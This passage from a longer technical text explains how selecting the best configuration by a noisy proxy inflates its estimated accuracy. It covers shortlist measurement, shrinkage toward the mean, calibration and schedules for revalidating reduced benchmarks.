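The most direct way to detect the curse is to validate the proxy on configurations that the search selected. In the example with 1,000 configurations, the estimates for a random sample would be correct on average, so the developer would not learn that the winner's estimate is 3.6 points too high. Li and colleagues did validate on 20 configurations that their search selected, but cMAE leaves out any constant excess. Only the average difference between the raw estimates and the measurements would show how much the search inflated the estimates.

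Such a test only shows how large the problem is. To improve the choice, the developer can measure a shortlist. In the example, error-free measurements of the ten configurations with the highest estimates would reduce the expected regret from 1.6 to about 0.3 points. This works whatever caused the proxy's errors, as long as the shortlist contains a good configuration. Lu and colleagues include this step in their method, using the new device to measure every network selected with the proxy and discarding those that are not on the frontier.

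The measurements of the shortlist are noisy too, so the highest one will again tend to be too high, though by less. If ten configurations are equally accurate and their measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best measured accuracy will be 2.3 points too high on average. The developer can use these measurements to choose the winner and then test it again on new questions. The second result is unbiased because it wasn't used to make the choice. Averaging the two results would reintroduce part of the bias.

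Shrinking the estimates takes fewer measurements. The developer moves each estimate toward the average by multiplying its distance from the average by the reliability. In the example, this reduces the winner's estimated lead from 11.7 to 8.1 points, which is correct on average. If all estimates are equally noisy, shrinking leaves their order unchanged and so can't improve the choice. If some are noisier than others, it can:

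| | Estimate | Error (standard deviation) | Fraction kept | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration X | 86% | 4 points | 0.36 | 80.9% |
| Configuration Y | 84% | 1 point | 0.90 | 83.4% |

Here the average accuracy is 78%, and the true accuracies again have a standard deviation of three points. X looks better before shrinking, but Y looks better afterwards because its high estimate is less likely to be luck.

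To shrink the estimates, the developer needs a paired sample to determine *s* and *e*. An affine calibration fitted by least squares has a similar effect, because noise in the estimates flattens the fitted line. Both methods can fail after a change of model or hardware, because they assume the errors are the same size as in the paired sample. Measuring a shortlist under the new conditions avoids that assumption.

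### When to validate again

Repeating the validation on a fixed schedule is simple but can miss a sudden change. Song and colleagues, who predict agent scores from cheap questions, advise refreshing the reference models periodically and warn that errors may grow for models with a new architecture or training method. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs and reselecting the tasks if ρ falls below 0.75.

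That threshold is low, because under the normal model a ρ of 0.75 puts about 22% of pairs in the wrong order. A developer also can't reliably tell from a few full runs whether ρ has crossed it, since a ρ of 0.75 from ten agents has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.95. The reduced test itself can give earlier warnings, for example when new agents solve nearly all of its tasks or score outside the range covered by the validation.

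*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* also estimates how reliable each predicted score is. It tests whether seven properties of benchmarks and nine of models are linked to prediction error. It correlates some properties with the error, and tests others by removing part of the data and checking whether predictions for the same benchmark or model get worse. Reliability depended on how many scores were known for the model and the benchmark, whether the data included similar models and related benchmarks, and how recent the other models were.

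BenchPress combines these factors with how much several prediction methods disagree. For each predicted score, it gives a probability that the prediction is trustworthy and an interval meant to contain the true score 90% of the time. A developer can use these to choose which benchmarks to run, starting with those whose intervals are too wide for the decision at hand.

These warnings can fail for the same reason as the predictions. The interval widths are based on errors on scores that the researchers already had, so the 90% rate holds only if errors on new models are similar. Disagreement between methods is a useful sign that a prediction may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because all the methods learn from the same older models and may all underestimate a much stronger one. Running a few benchmarks on which the methods agree, as well as those on which they disagree,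 would reveal such a shared error.
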